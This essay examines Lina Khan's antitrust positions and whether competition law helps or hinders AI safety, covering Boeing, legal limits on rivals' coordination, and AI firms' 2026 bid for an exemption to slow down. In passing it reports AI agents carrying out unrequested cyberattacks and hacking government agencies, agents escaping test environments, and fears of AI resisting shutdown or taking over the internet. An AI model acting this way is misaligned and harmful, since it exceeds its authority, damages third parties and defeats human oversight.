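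Khan's own agency had approved Boeing's merger with McDonnell Douglas. The FTC closed its investigation in July 1997 after interviewing more than forty airlines, and four of the five commissioners concluded that McDonnell Douglas was no longer a meaningful competitor in commercial aircraft. They denied that they were creating a national champion and called the argument for having one "almost certainly a delusion", so they shared Khan's opposition to national champions. The fifth commissioner wanted to pursue the case further and noted in a separate statement that McDonnell Douglas had won 4% of new orders in 1996. The European Commission concluded that the merger would strengthen a dominant position, according to Australian Competition Law, a legal reference site. Khan was not alone in objecting to the deal, but competition from a company with 4% of new orders probably wasn't what had kept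 Boeing careful.

The most detailed evidence comes from an 18-month investigation by the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee. Its report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff, describes how competition shaped the plane. In 2011 the head of American Airlines told Boeing's chief executive that the airline was about to order hundreds of planes from Airbus. Boeing had been planning an entirely new aircraft, at an estimated cost of about $10 billion. It decided instead to put new engines on the existing 737, for about $3 billion, and set an aggressive schedule.

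The larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing also wanted to assure airlines that pilots of the older 737 would not need simulator training, which gave managers a reason to play down the new software. In both crashes, the sensor gave a false reading and MCAS forced the plane into a dive.

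Khan's critics can use this history to show that rivalry makes companies cut corners. But the committee also found "regulatory capture" at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had let Boeing employees do some of its certification work. In *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the committee added that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying, and the second crash came three months later.

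By then Boeing was racing a single rival and was so important that its regulator found it hard to refuse the company. Frontier AI also has a few powerful companies in a close race, so the case is relevant, though not quite for the reason Khan gave. It shows that a concentrated industry can suffer from regulatory capture and racing at the same time, but not that Boeing would have been more careful with five competitors instead of one.

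Khan's later versions were more cautious. In the 2025 article she wrote that the merger had damaged Boeing's culture, which is close to ITIF's own explanation. In July 2026 she told Krugman that a lack of competition "probably played a role" and that the move away from an engineering culture was another factor.

### Capture can weaken rules or tilt them

Khan came closest to connecting market power with AI safety in one sentence of the 2025 article. She warned that executives of the technology giants, who seemed eager to make deals with the new administration, might ask it to "pare back sensible efforts to require adequate testing of models" before release. She did not say what the tests should look for. The rest of the sentence raises a more familiar worry, that the government might let a dominant company buy a young competitor.

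By July 2026 she was describing a different danger. She told Krugman that the White House had begun with a hands-off approach to AI but now took more interest in particular models and when companies released them. She saw "a very serious risk of capture", in which the largest companies would use their access to get rules that favored them over startups. When Krugman suggested that officials might cite national security to keep out a better Chinese model, or write contracts to suit big donors, she called it "a huge concern".

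These two kinds of capture affect safety differently. If incumbents persuade the government to drop testing, dangerous models are more likely to reach the public. If they persuade it to adopt tests that only rich companies can afford, the tests hurt startups but may still catch dangerous models. Someone who worries mainly about catastrophe might accept the second outcome, while Khan would object to both.

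This is one of the stronger steps in the argument, because large companies have more money and better access than small ones. The FAA's deference to Boeing also supports it. But breaking up or restraining large companies would not end lobbying against safety rules, since Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in startups, had also asked for lighter oversight.

### Does competition make developers more careful?

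There is little direct evidence either way. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review, found a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, so it drew on economic theory and other industries. Some early airlines, for example, had high fixed costs and thin profit margins, and sometimes cut corners on safety to keep fares competitive. The report described similar conditions in AI, where a developer that adopts strict standards alone may fall behind. It also noted that a company can lose its users' trust by releasing a risky model, which gives it a reason to be careful.

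The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), gave the clearest example of the problem, in which a developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Developers also don't bear all the harm from AI, much of which falls on people who are neither developers nor their customers. Developers also worry about racing. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's charter, where the company feared that the last stage of building human-level AI could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

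A simple model of such a race, using invented figures, shows why the number of rivals could matter. Suppose the first developer to release wins a market worth $10 billion. If all developers spend six months testing, each is equally likely to win. A developer that skips the tests while the others run them is certain to win, but it expects to lose $6 billion in lawsuits and damaged trust.

With two developers, testing is worth $5 billion to each on average and skipping it is worth $4 billion, so both will test. With five, testing is worth $2 billion and skipping it is still worth $4 billion, so each is tempted to skip it. A lone developer would win the market whether or not it tests, so it has no reason to hurry. On this reasoning, the market Khan prefers, with many competitors, is the most dangerous.

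The model leaves out Khan's strongest point, that a company without rivals may have little reason to make a good product, including a safe one. Customers who can go elsewhere may reward a developer for being careful, at least about dangers they can see. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) offers some theoretical support for this. It modeled an industry in which one company supplies a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally led those firms to invest more in safety than would have maximized the industry's profits. But the supplier might invest too little, because it was not fully paid for the benefits its safety work brought to others.

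Tsoy's result suggests that competition among the businesses that use AI models helps. It doesn't cover a race between the companies that train them, because Tsoy's analysis includes only one such company. The harms Tsoy considers include toxic content and misinformation, which a customer is more likely to notice than a small chance of catastrophe.

### Responsibility upstream

Another of Khan's ideas partly answers the objection about racing. On *Hard Fork* she said that responsibility for AI harms should fall upstream, on the companies with the knowledge and money to prevent them. She compared this to robocalls, where the callers are numerous and hard to find but far fewer companies carry their calls. Daniel (2024), in *FTC Chair Lina Khan plans to go after Big Tech’s ‘mob boss’*, reported her saying that it was more effective to go after the boss than "the henchman at the bottom", though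 she was describing how the FTC chose its cases in general.

In the hypothetical race, holding upstream developers responsible would make skipping the tests more expensive. A developer that expected to lose $10 billion by skipping them would gain nothing from it, however many rivals it had. Tsoy's finding that the upstream company may underinvest also supports upstream responsibility. Having many competitors, each with heavy responsibility, could then be safer than either a monopoly or an unregulated race.

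But the threat of damages is a weak deterrent against the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue it. Enforcers would have to act before a release, which the FTC would have found difficult under its unfairness power. Enforcement against upstream developers is also easiest when there are few of them, so having more, as Khan wanted, would make it harder to hold them all responsible.

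At Carnegie, Khan asked whether antitrust was enough to control market power in AI or whether the government needed "an additional set of policy tools" like those it uses for infrastructure, according to Mintz. Her question concerned market power, but her later support for testing requirements suggests that she saw room for safety rules as well.

### Breakthroughs and loss of control

Khan's other complaint about monopolists was that they innovate in small steps. She told Krugman that they are good at improving existing technology but that the biggest advances have come from outsiders. Her example in the 2025 article was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google developed it in 2017 but made little use of it until some of its researchers left for other companies.

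Khan meant this as an argument for competition, but it may worry someone who fears a catastrophe. If monopolists improve AI more slowly, everyone else has more time to prepare. Many people in AI safety most fear a sudden leap by an outsider. Outsiders might also find better ways to make AI safe, which would help Khan's case, but the innovations she discussed were commercial.

Khan's examples were about resilience, product quality and who should answer for harm, and none was about people losing control of an AI system. The closest was the 737 MAX, although she did not use it to make that point. On the Lion Air flight that crashed in 2018, the plane's MCAS software pushed the nose down more than twenty times while the pilots tried to raise it. But MCAS was simple software responding to a bad sensor, and people could turn it off. According to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee,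 an off-duty pilot in the cockpit of the same plane the day before had recognized the problem and told the crew to flip two switches that disabled it. Researchers who worry about loss of control are concerned about an AI system that could prevent people from turning it off.

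## How did the FTC treat cooperation between competitors for a good cause?

If racing tempts AI developers to skip safety tests, they could agree not to, but section 1 of the Sherman Act applies to agreements between rivals whatever their purpose. Courts have given little weight to the argument that an agreement serves the public good, and Khan applied similar reasoning to mergers. In December 2024, near the end of her term, the FTC withdrew the main guidance for companies that want to work with competitors. None of this was about AI safety, so anyone asking what it means for frontier developers has to reason from cases about engineers, defense lawyers and hospitals.

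### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 covers only joint action. A developer that delays a model on its own initiative doesn't violate it, even if it hopes others will follow and they do. But companies can make an agreement without signing anything. A court may infer one from circumstantial evidence, for example if rivals meet and then all change course in a way that would have made no business sense for any of them alone. A simultaneous pause in AI development could look suspicious because each developer could win customers by carrying on while the others waited.

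A promise in OpenAI's charter shows how a company's own decision can turn into an agreement. OpenAI said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that a promise to stop competing might be unilateral, but that the other project would presumably have to consent to the help. If OpenAI kept the promise, a court might see an agreement to restrict output.

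Section 5 reaches a little further, because the FTC has used it against invitations to collude. In 2006 it settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had described, on a call with investors, the terms on which the company would end a price war with its only rival. The FTC did not need to show that the rival had accepted. A chief executive who announces that the company will stop training larger models if its competitors do the same takes some legal risk. The risk is much smaller if the announcement is really a request for legislation, because competitors may jointly ask Congress for a law that would slow them all down.

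### Two ways to judge an agreement

Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, or "per se", including agreements to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers. The plaintiff has to prove that the agreement existed, and the defendants can't argue that it was reasonable. The Justice Department can prosecute such agreements as crimes, with prison terms of up to ten years. In *Questions for the Record*, her written answers to senators, Khan (2022) said that the FTC might refer gig companies to the department for possible prosecution if they agreed to fix wages or not to hire each other's workers.

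Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants must then show that it also helps competition, for instance by making a new product possible. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit with less harm to competition. Under either approach, a private plaintiff who wins can normally collect three times its damages.

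The Supreme Court has ruled that, despite its name, the rule of reason does not let a judge weigh benefits such as saving lives when deciding whether an agreement is legal.

### The engineers who would not discuss fees

The National Society of Professional Engineers had about 69,000 members and an ethics code that stopped them from discussing fees with a prospective client until the client had chosen an engineer. Clients therefore couldn't compare prices. When the government sued, the society said the rule protected the public because competing on price would tempt engineers to do hasty or inferior work, and people might die in the buildings they designed.

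The society's argument is close to the argument that racing makes AI developers careless, and it may well have been right about some engineers. The trial court made no finding on whether it was true, and in 1978 the Supreme Court held that its truth didn't matter. Congress had already decided that competition is good for quality and safety as well as for prices, so defendants cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Justice John Paul Stevens called the society's defense "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". He wrote that anyone who thought a particular industry needed different treatment should take the argument to Congress.

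Stevens accepted that professional ethics rules can promote competition, and he allowed the society to write a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. But he objected to a rule that protected the public by eliminating price competition altogether.

The FTC won a similar case in 1990. About a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor people accused of crimes had stopped taking new cases until the city raised their pay. The Supreme Court was willing to assume that their old pay had been unreasonably low and that the raise had led to better legal defense. It still upheld the FTC's view that the boycott was illegal per se.

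Lower courts have occasionally been more flexible. MIT and the Ivy League universities had agreed on how much financial aid to offer students admitted by more than one of them. In 1993 a federal appeals court told the trial judge to look more carefully at MIT's claim that the agreement helped needy students attend. But the court could treat wider access as a gain in consumer choice, which is a benefit to competition. Developers who wanted to rely on this case would have to describe safety as a benefit to competition too, perhaps as a matter of product quality.

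### Sharing a flaw, adopting a test and agreeing to wait

Suppose a developer finds a way of wording a request that makes its own model and its rivals' models give instructions for building a weapon. It can warn the other companies with little antitrust risk. In a 2014 policy statement, the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats should not raise antitrust concerns. The agencies specifically left that policy in place in *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024), because such sharing is valuable and the information is very technical.

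Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which created an antitrust exemption for companies that exchange threat indicators and defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the exemption already covers research shared between AI developers, but recommends that Congress say so explicitly. The wording of the dangerous request closely resembles an ordinary software flaw. A finding that a model is unexpectedly good at designing viruses is further from what Congress had in mind. As with test results, either warning would be safer if it left out commercial details such as prices and training plans.

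A common safety test is also likely to be lawful, but with more conditions. In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, a comment on the agencies' 2026 inquiry into replacement guidance, former FTC general counsel Abbott (2026) argues that shared tests can help competition by reducing uncertainty for users and developers. Abbott accepts that a common test may influence how companies design their products, but notes that almost every standard does. Legality depends on whether the companies are pursuing a technical aim or trying to exclude a rival without good reason.

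That danger is real. In the 1970s, a small company, Hydrolevel, made a safety device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of the dominant manufacturer helped write an official-looking letter from the engineering society that maintained the boiler safety code, suggesting that Hydrolevel's design did not comply. The manufacturer's sales staff then used the letter to discourage customers. In 1982, the Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law. If three large AI companies wrote a safety test, a startup that failed it might suspect them of something similar. The companies could reduce that suspicion by publishing their reasons and letting outsiders take part.

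The legal risk also depends on what the developers agree to do with the results. An agreement to run the same test and publish the scores leaves each company free to decide what to do with its own model. An agreement not to release models that fail is riskier because it keeps products off the market, though the companies could defend it as a minimum quality standard. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models. Felstead suggests they may have left out unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention.

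Suppose five frontier developers agree in January not to train a larger model before July. This is the hardest case to defend. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause might be the most useful safety measure available, but concedes that a court could easily treat it as a restriction of output, one of the main things the Sherman Act was meant to prevent.

The developers could argue that courts condemn outright only familiar arrangements with no plausible benefit, and that a pause for safety is new. Winning that argument would do more to protect their executives from prosecution than to save the agreement. Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff could still show that customers would wait longer for better models and that the developers had stopped competing on an important part of their research. The developers would answer that the larger models might be dangerous. If the danger came from competition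 itself, they would be making the same argument as the engineers.

The five companies would do better if the pause were a small part of a legitimate joint project, because courts allow restrictions that such a project reasonably needs. If they were building a shared safeguard and agreed to hold back the models it was meant to control until it worked, they could tie the delay to the project. A date chosen in advance would be harder to justify. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act would help with the project but not with the pause. It guarantees that qualifying ventures are judged under the rule of reason and can limit their liability to actual damages, but Felstead points out that it excludes agreements to restrict output.

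Enforcers have reason to be suspicious when competitors agree on dates, even for a good cause. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint program to develop pollution controls as a way to delay them, partly by agreeing not to install them before a set date. The companies settled that year without admitting wrongdoing. AI developers could similarly delay safety improvements by agreeing on a weak safety standard and promising not to exceed it.

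### Khan on social causes

Khan came closest to the question of AI safety when she discussed ESG, the environmental, social and governance goals that many companies adopted. At a Senate hearing on September 20, 2022, Republican Senator Tom Cotton asked her whether large companies such as the investment manager BlackRock were violating laws against collusion by pursuing those goals. According to the Washington Examiner's *FTC Chairwoman Khan rejects corporate ESG concessions in antitrust enforcement*, she replied that companies, which she did not name, had come to the FTC claiming an ESG exemption and that the agency had to explain "there is no such thing".

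Khan explained this further in her written answers to Senator Ted Cruz. As far as she knew, the FTC had not asked merging companies about their ESG policies, but some companies had raised the subject themselves and suggested that their policies could cure an otherwise illegal merger. She thought it "paramount" to remind them that antitrust law contained no such exemption, and she said the same about commitments to diversity.

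Republicans also worried that Khan might use antitrust to make companies adopt social goals. The Office of Rep. Fitzgerald (2022) published a December 5 letter to her that cited reports of the FTC asking unusual questions about ESG during a merger review. Khan assured House Republicans in a reply that ESG policies could never rescue an illegal deal, according to MLex's *Khan replies to Republican ESG inquiry*. She also told the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, that the agency firmly rejected ESG promises "and any other social justice type commitment", Legal Dive reported.

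On December 21, she explained her reasoning to a wider audience in a *Wall Street Journal* article called "ESG Won't Stop the FTC". She argued that the law prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition and doesn't require enforcers to choose between good and bad monopolies, so the FTC could not overlook an illegal deal just because the companies had promised some unrelated social benefit. Her argument was about what Congress had authorized her to do, so she didn't need to take a view on whether the benefit was worth having. A 1963 Supreme Court decision supported her, holding that a merger that harms competition is not lawful just because its overall social effects might be good.

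If Khan had applied the same reasoning to AI developers, she would have told them that wanting to prevent a catastrophe did not exempt them from antitrust law. But the parallel is imperfect because she was discussing mergers. When senators asked whether coordination on ESG could violate the Sherman Act, she said she would need to look into it in more detail. She also stressed that the promised benefits were unrelated to the deal. A company that offers to plant trees if the FTC approves its merger could plant them anyway, whereas the safety benefit of a pause in AI development would come from the restriction itself.

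That difference helps the developers less than it might seem to. The engineers also said that their restriction kept the public safe, and they lost. The Supreme Court's ruling against them is therefore a bigger obstacle to a pause than any of Khan's statements.

### Exemptions that governments had granted

Khan had some evidence about what happens when a government excuses companies from antitrust law for the public's benefit. Some states issue hospitals a "certificate of public advantage", which can protect a merger from antitrust law if a state agency, usually the health department, approves it. Khan told Senator Chuck Grassley that, according to research described in an August 2022 FTC policy paper, these certificates were often bad for the cost and quality of care and for health workers' wages. She also said that large hospital systems often had "tremendous local political influence",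 which could hinder antitrust enforcement.

This is more useful evidence about AI than the ESG exchanges, because the hospitals had to persuade a public authority and their plans were supposed to have a social benefit. It suggests that government approval may not be enough if the companies are powerful and the official supervising them has little independence. But a hospital merger is hard to undo, and the merged hospital can go on raising prices for years. Companies would have less opportunity to exploit a six-month pause that ends automatically.

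Khan's Commission supported the long-standing antitrust exemption for workers who organize together, and issued a policy statement on it on January 14, 2025. Ferguson (2025) dissented, objecting that the outgoing Commission was announcing plans it would not be in office to carry out. Supporting this exemption was consistent with telling merging companies that no ESG exemption existed, because Congress had created the exemption for workers. No comparable statute covered an agreement among AI developers to slow down.

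### How the Commission treated justifications in 2022

Khan's remarks on ESG were her own, but in November 2022 a majority of the Commission approved a general policy on justifications in its statement on unfair methods of competition. Morgan Lewis' *Federal Trade Commission Announces Expanded Enforcement Authority Under Section 5* (2022) warned that the agency might now challenge conduct it considered contrary to the "spirit" of the antitrust laws.

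Under the policy, the Commission would consider whether conduct was, for example, coercive, collusive or exclusionary, and whether it tended to harm competitive conditions. The clearer the unfairness, the less evidence of harm the Commission would need. A company could offer a justification, but it had to prove that the justification was genuine, that courts would recognize it, and that it outweighed the harm. Any restriction had to be narrow. The Commission would not simply add up costs and benefits, and it thought the most obviously unfair conduct was the least likely to be justified.

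Commissioner Christine Wilson, the only dissenter, compared this to the Monopoly card that sends a player directly to jail. She meant that a company would have almost no chance once the Commission found its conduct unfair on its face. The comparison is a little exaggerated, since the majority left room for a defense, but the policy gave companies no clear way to know in advance which justifications would succeed.

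The Commission said that the benefits of cooperation could not fall outside the market where the harm occurred, which would be especially awkward for AI developers. A pause would harm customers who wanted a better model. If it prevented a catastrophe, the benefit would go to everyone, including billions of people who had never bought an AI product. The customers would benefit too, but their survival would be hard to count as a benefit in the market for chatbots. A shared test would fit the policy better because it restricts competition very little and customers can use the results to choose a model.

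### The guidelines the FTC withdrew

For more than twenty years, companies could consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the FTC and the Justice Department issued in April 2000. The topics covered included joint research, information sharing and some work by trade associations, according to Foley & Lardner's *FTC and DOJ Withdraw Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2025). Mondaq's *Out With the Old, In With the Statutes and Caselaw Again* quotes the agencies' statement that many collaborations were "not only benign but procompetitive" and says the agencies meant the guidelines' "safety zones" to give companies some certainty.

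The agencies said they would not normally challenge a collaboration inside a safety zone. One zone covered companies whose combined share of each affected market was no more than 20%. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent groups had the assets and incentive to do similar work. Two frontier developers that pooled their safety research might have qualified, as long as three comparable competitors stayed out of the project. A project that included every leading developer would not have qualified, though it could still have been lawful. Neither zone covered agreements that were illegal per se, so the guidelines had never given much assurance to companies planning a pause.

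On December 11, 2024, the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew the guidelines without replacing them. They said that courts had since decided many important cases about competitors working together, and that the guidelines relied on other policies the agencies had already withdrawn. They also said that the safety zones risked creating safe harbors with no basis in the antitrust statutes. They mentioned AI once, alongside pricing algorithms and new kinds of business combination, in a list of changes the guidelines had failed to address.

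The guidelines did need revision because they depended on withdrawn policies, but the argument that newer cases had made them outdated is weaker. The agencies conceded that parts of the guidelines might still describe the law accurately. Vinson & Elkins' *FTC and DOJ Withdraw Longstanding Competitor Collaborations Guidance* called the argument debatable and noted that the agencies had not explained how the newer cases changed the law. In one of those cases, a 2021 ruling against the college sports association NCAA, the Supreme Court reaffirmed an old rule. It cited the engineers' case and refused to give the NCAA special treatment for its educational aims.

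The Commission voted 3–2, with Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya in the majority. The FTC's press release listed separate statements by Bedoya and the two dissenters but none by Khan, so the only known source for her reasons is the joint statement she voted for.

Neither dissenter defended the guidelines in detail. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, agreed that the Commission should review its guidance from time to time, but thought 40 days before the inauguration was too late for the Biden-era Commission to do so. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, also objected to the timing and complained that the withdrawal left businesses "grasping in the dark".

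Bedoya (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*, answered that companies could consult the statutes and court decisions, and that leaving flawed advice in place would have been worse because companies might have relied on it. He responded to the complaint about timing by writing, "We are not on vacation." He expected the next administration to issue new guidance. Holyoak replied that not every business has an antitrust lawyer "on speed dial", and that by Bedoya's logic the FTC would never need to publish guidance.

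Holyoak had the stronger argument. The majority could have kept the sound parts of the guidelines until a replacement was ready, or at least explained which parts were unsound. Even a large AI company's lawyers would have found no court decision about rivals agreeing to delay a dangerous model. The withdrawal removed the agencies' own account of how they would judge a collaboration, though it did not make any collaboration illegal, since the guidelines had never been binding.

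Companies could still ask the FTC for an advisory opinion on a specific plan, or ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Felstead considers the letters more onerous than general guidance because developers would have to bring the department a particular proposal. They would also have to do so before acting, which is a problem if they have just discovered something dangerous and want to respond within days.

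### The 2023 safety commitments

Some cooperation on AI safety began while Khan was chair. In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and sharing information about risks with each other and with governments. Later that month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work.

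It is unclear if the FTC ever took a position on whether these arrangements complied with antitrust law. The joint withdrawal statement and the three commissioners' statements published with it mention neither the commitments nor the Forum. Holyoak's later comment on the commitments was about free speech.

The AI companies could not safely have read the FTC's silence as approval. In a 1940 case about oil companies that had propped up gasoline prices, the Supreme Court held that informal encouragement from government officials gave the companies no immunity. An invitation from the White House would not give AI companies immunity either. But the FTC's silence was not a threat, because the agency has no duty to comment on every industry body, and courts usually apply the rule of reason to cooperation like testing models and sharing information about risks. The companies had not promised the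 White House that they would slow down.

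## What answer did AI companies get when they asked for an antitrust exemption in 2026?

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for a slowdown, which the safety commitments of 2023 had not promised. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said some of the necessary cooperation would need an antitrust waiver. Most of the responses were hostile. The FTC's chair was suspicious, four consumers sued, and Khan, by then a private citizen, said the government already had laws it could use against dangerous AI products.

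### Permission to talk and permission to slow down

Anthropic had at first urged regulators only to "issue guidance" on which kinds of safety coordination the law permits, as quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. By June 2026, in an essay on recursive self-improvement (an AI system designing and building its own successor without human help), it was discussing a coordinated, verified pause. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent such a pause.

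Amodei published his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), on September 12. He gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had begun to build the next generation of AI, and progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that in 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it to study and correct their models.

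His plan had three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. Second, frontier developers in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

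The antitrust problem arose in the second step. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging, and will require government support". He thought companies would need a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Governments would only have to permit these conversations, not join them, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

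Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered the same day. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote, promising to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk posted, "Dario is right." Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would go ahead without an exemption or a new law, and that pacing was not the same as stopping, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, Stan reported. Altman had also told his staff that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work and seek coordination with other developers, according to the Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*.

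Amodei's second step combined two things that antitrust law treats very differently: discussions about safety and agreements on pace. Much of the safety discussion, such as two developers comparing how their agents got out of a test environment, was probably lawful already, especially if the companies left out prices and product plans. An agreement on pace, such as a promise by every developer to wait three months before using a new model to help build the next, restricts output, and a waiver that covered only conversations would not protect it.

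In practice, discussing safety is hard to separate from coordinating releases. Developers who discuss how long a safety test should take are also discussing when they will release their models. If they talk and then all slow down, a court may treat the talks as evidence of an agreement. A waiver for conversations would therefore help the companies most if it also stopped plaintiffs from using those conversations against them, which would make it broader than it sounds.

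Others described the request in broader terms than Amodei had. Reuters reported that he wanted permission for competitors to coordinate a slower pace. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption" to pursue a coordinated slowdown. It is unclear whether the companies had started asking for more or people were describing the same request less favorably.

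According to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, a report on a small news site, Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bipartisan bill in July to create an antitrust exemption for AI developers that share information about threats. If that description is right, this narrower exemption would have covered warnings between companies but not an agreement to slow down.

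Even a generous American exemption would not have protected the companies from antitrust law elsewhere. Constantin noted that the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that the closest thing it has offered since then is for competitors who set sustainability standards together.

### Khan and the penny candy case

Khan responded on X on September 13, the day after Amodei's essay. She wrote that law enforcers could already charge companies and their chief executives over dangerous, defective or "unvetted" products, as Wright (2026) reported in *A Reminder From Lina Khan*. She did not want the debate about new rules to obscure her old point that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books".

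She had used that phrase since 2023 but now applied it to safety. She also suggested a legal theory that does not appear in her main texts as chair. She wrote that a developer might engage in an unfair method of competition if it pursued dangerous behavior while "aware that doing so may compel rivals to do the same".

Her authority was *FTC v. R. F. Keppel & Bro.*, a 1934 Supreme Court case. Keppel sold penny candies in packages that worked like a lottery. A few pieces had a penny hidden in the wrapper, so the lucky child got the candy free. Children liked the game, and competitors lost sales if they refused to sell candy this way because they thought it wrong to teach children to gamble. The FTC ordered Keppel to stop. An appeals court set the order aside, but the Supreme Court sided with the FTC.

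The Court held that a method of competition can be unfair even if it is not a crime and does not resemble the practices courts had condemned in earlier antitrust cases. It objected to competition in which companies lose business unless they adopt a practice they are "under a powerful moral compulsion not to adopt". But it made clear that the FTC could not ban every unethical practice. Wright's description of the case as outlawing a "race to the bottom" is a little too strong, since the Court upheld one order against one way of selling candy to children.

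*Keppel* is still a clever choice because it belongs to the competition half of Section 5, which does not require the FTC to prove that substantial injury was likely. The consumer protection half does, and that is very difficult to prove when the danger is a small chance of catastrophe. Suppose a developer lets AI agents build its next model with little monitoring and gains two months on its competitors, knowing that they will have to do the same or fall behind. Without having to estimate the chance of a disaster, the FTC could argue that this method was unfair because it put careful companies at a disadvantage.

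The FTC would still find such a case hard to win. Candy makers who refused to sell lotteries to children could point to a clear moral rule. AI developers disagree about which shortcuts are unacceptable, and most of the leading ones are racing, so the FTC would first have to identify a specific practice that responsible companies avoid. It could hardly object to speed alone, because competition is supposed to make companies improve their products quickly. In the 1980s, appeals courts also rejected several FTC attempts to use Section 5 against conduct the Sherman Act did not reach.

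In both *Keppel* and the engineers' case of 1978, someone claimed that competition was pushing careful people toward worse conduct. The engineers tried to fix this with an agreement among themselves and lost, while in *Keppel* a public agency fixed it with an order and won. Khan and Amodei worried about the same kind of race, but she pointed to a remedy that an enforcer controls, while he wanted one that the companies would largely control themselves.

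Alvaro Bedoya, Khan's former colleague on the Commission, was blunter. He wrote the same day that any attempt by AI companies to get around antitrust law deserved "deep skepticism", given the economics of the industry and the threat they faced from open models. He called the talk of extinction a "hyperbolic strawman" that companies were using to justify "a cartel of billionaire AI companies". In 2023 he had been less critical of such fears. His position is easier to hold than Khan's, because someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated sees little harm in opposing a pact to reduce it.

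### "Morally" binding

On September 29, technology executives met Trump at the White House and signed a voluntary accord. Trump called it a "constitution" and stressed that the industry would police itself. When someone asked whether it was binding, he said it was "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

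Khan rejected it on television on October 4. "Self-regulation efforts by big tech have been a proven failure," she said. She recalled that about a decade earlier social media companies had also suggested that existing laws no longer fit their technology and had offered to police themselves. As Trump described it, the accord also lacked the outside enforcer that her former colleague Samuel Levine had considered essential in 2023.

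The FTC had confirmed a few days earlier that it was investigating several AI companies for possible deception and harm to consumers. This looked like the use of existing law that Khan had been asking for, but she said people should take it "with a huge grain of salt" because the FTC's chair had said plainly that Trump alone decided what the agency would do. By then the Supreme Court had also confirmed that a president could fire commissioners at will.

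This exposes a weakness in Khan's September argument. Existing law restrains a developer only if an enforcer is willing to use it, and she did not trust the enforcer best placed to do so. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can bring some cases, but they cannot enforce Section 5.

Khan may have had this in mind when she said in the same interview that "Congress needs to legislate," comparing AI to railroads, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power. Congress first regulated railroads mainly to stop them from abusing their customers, whereas a drug company or a nuclear plant needs the government's permission before it can sell or operate. In the remarks that ABC News quoted, Khan did not say which approach she preferred. Her call for a new law was compatible with what she had written in September, and she had held both positions as chair.

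Her most useful legal point was that chief executives were describing their agents as "going rogue" when, according to press reports, they had been "very much on notice" that their systems could behave this way. OpenAI had just disclosed that it had hacked a second Australian government agency. Asked whether executives could be personally responsible, she said there were "very serious questions" when there was a pattern of dangerous behavior and companies still weren't putting full guardrails in place.

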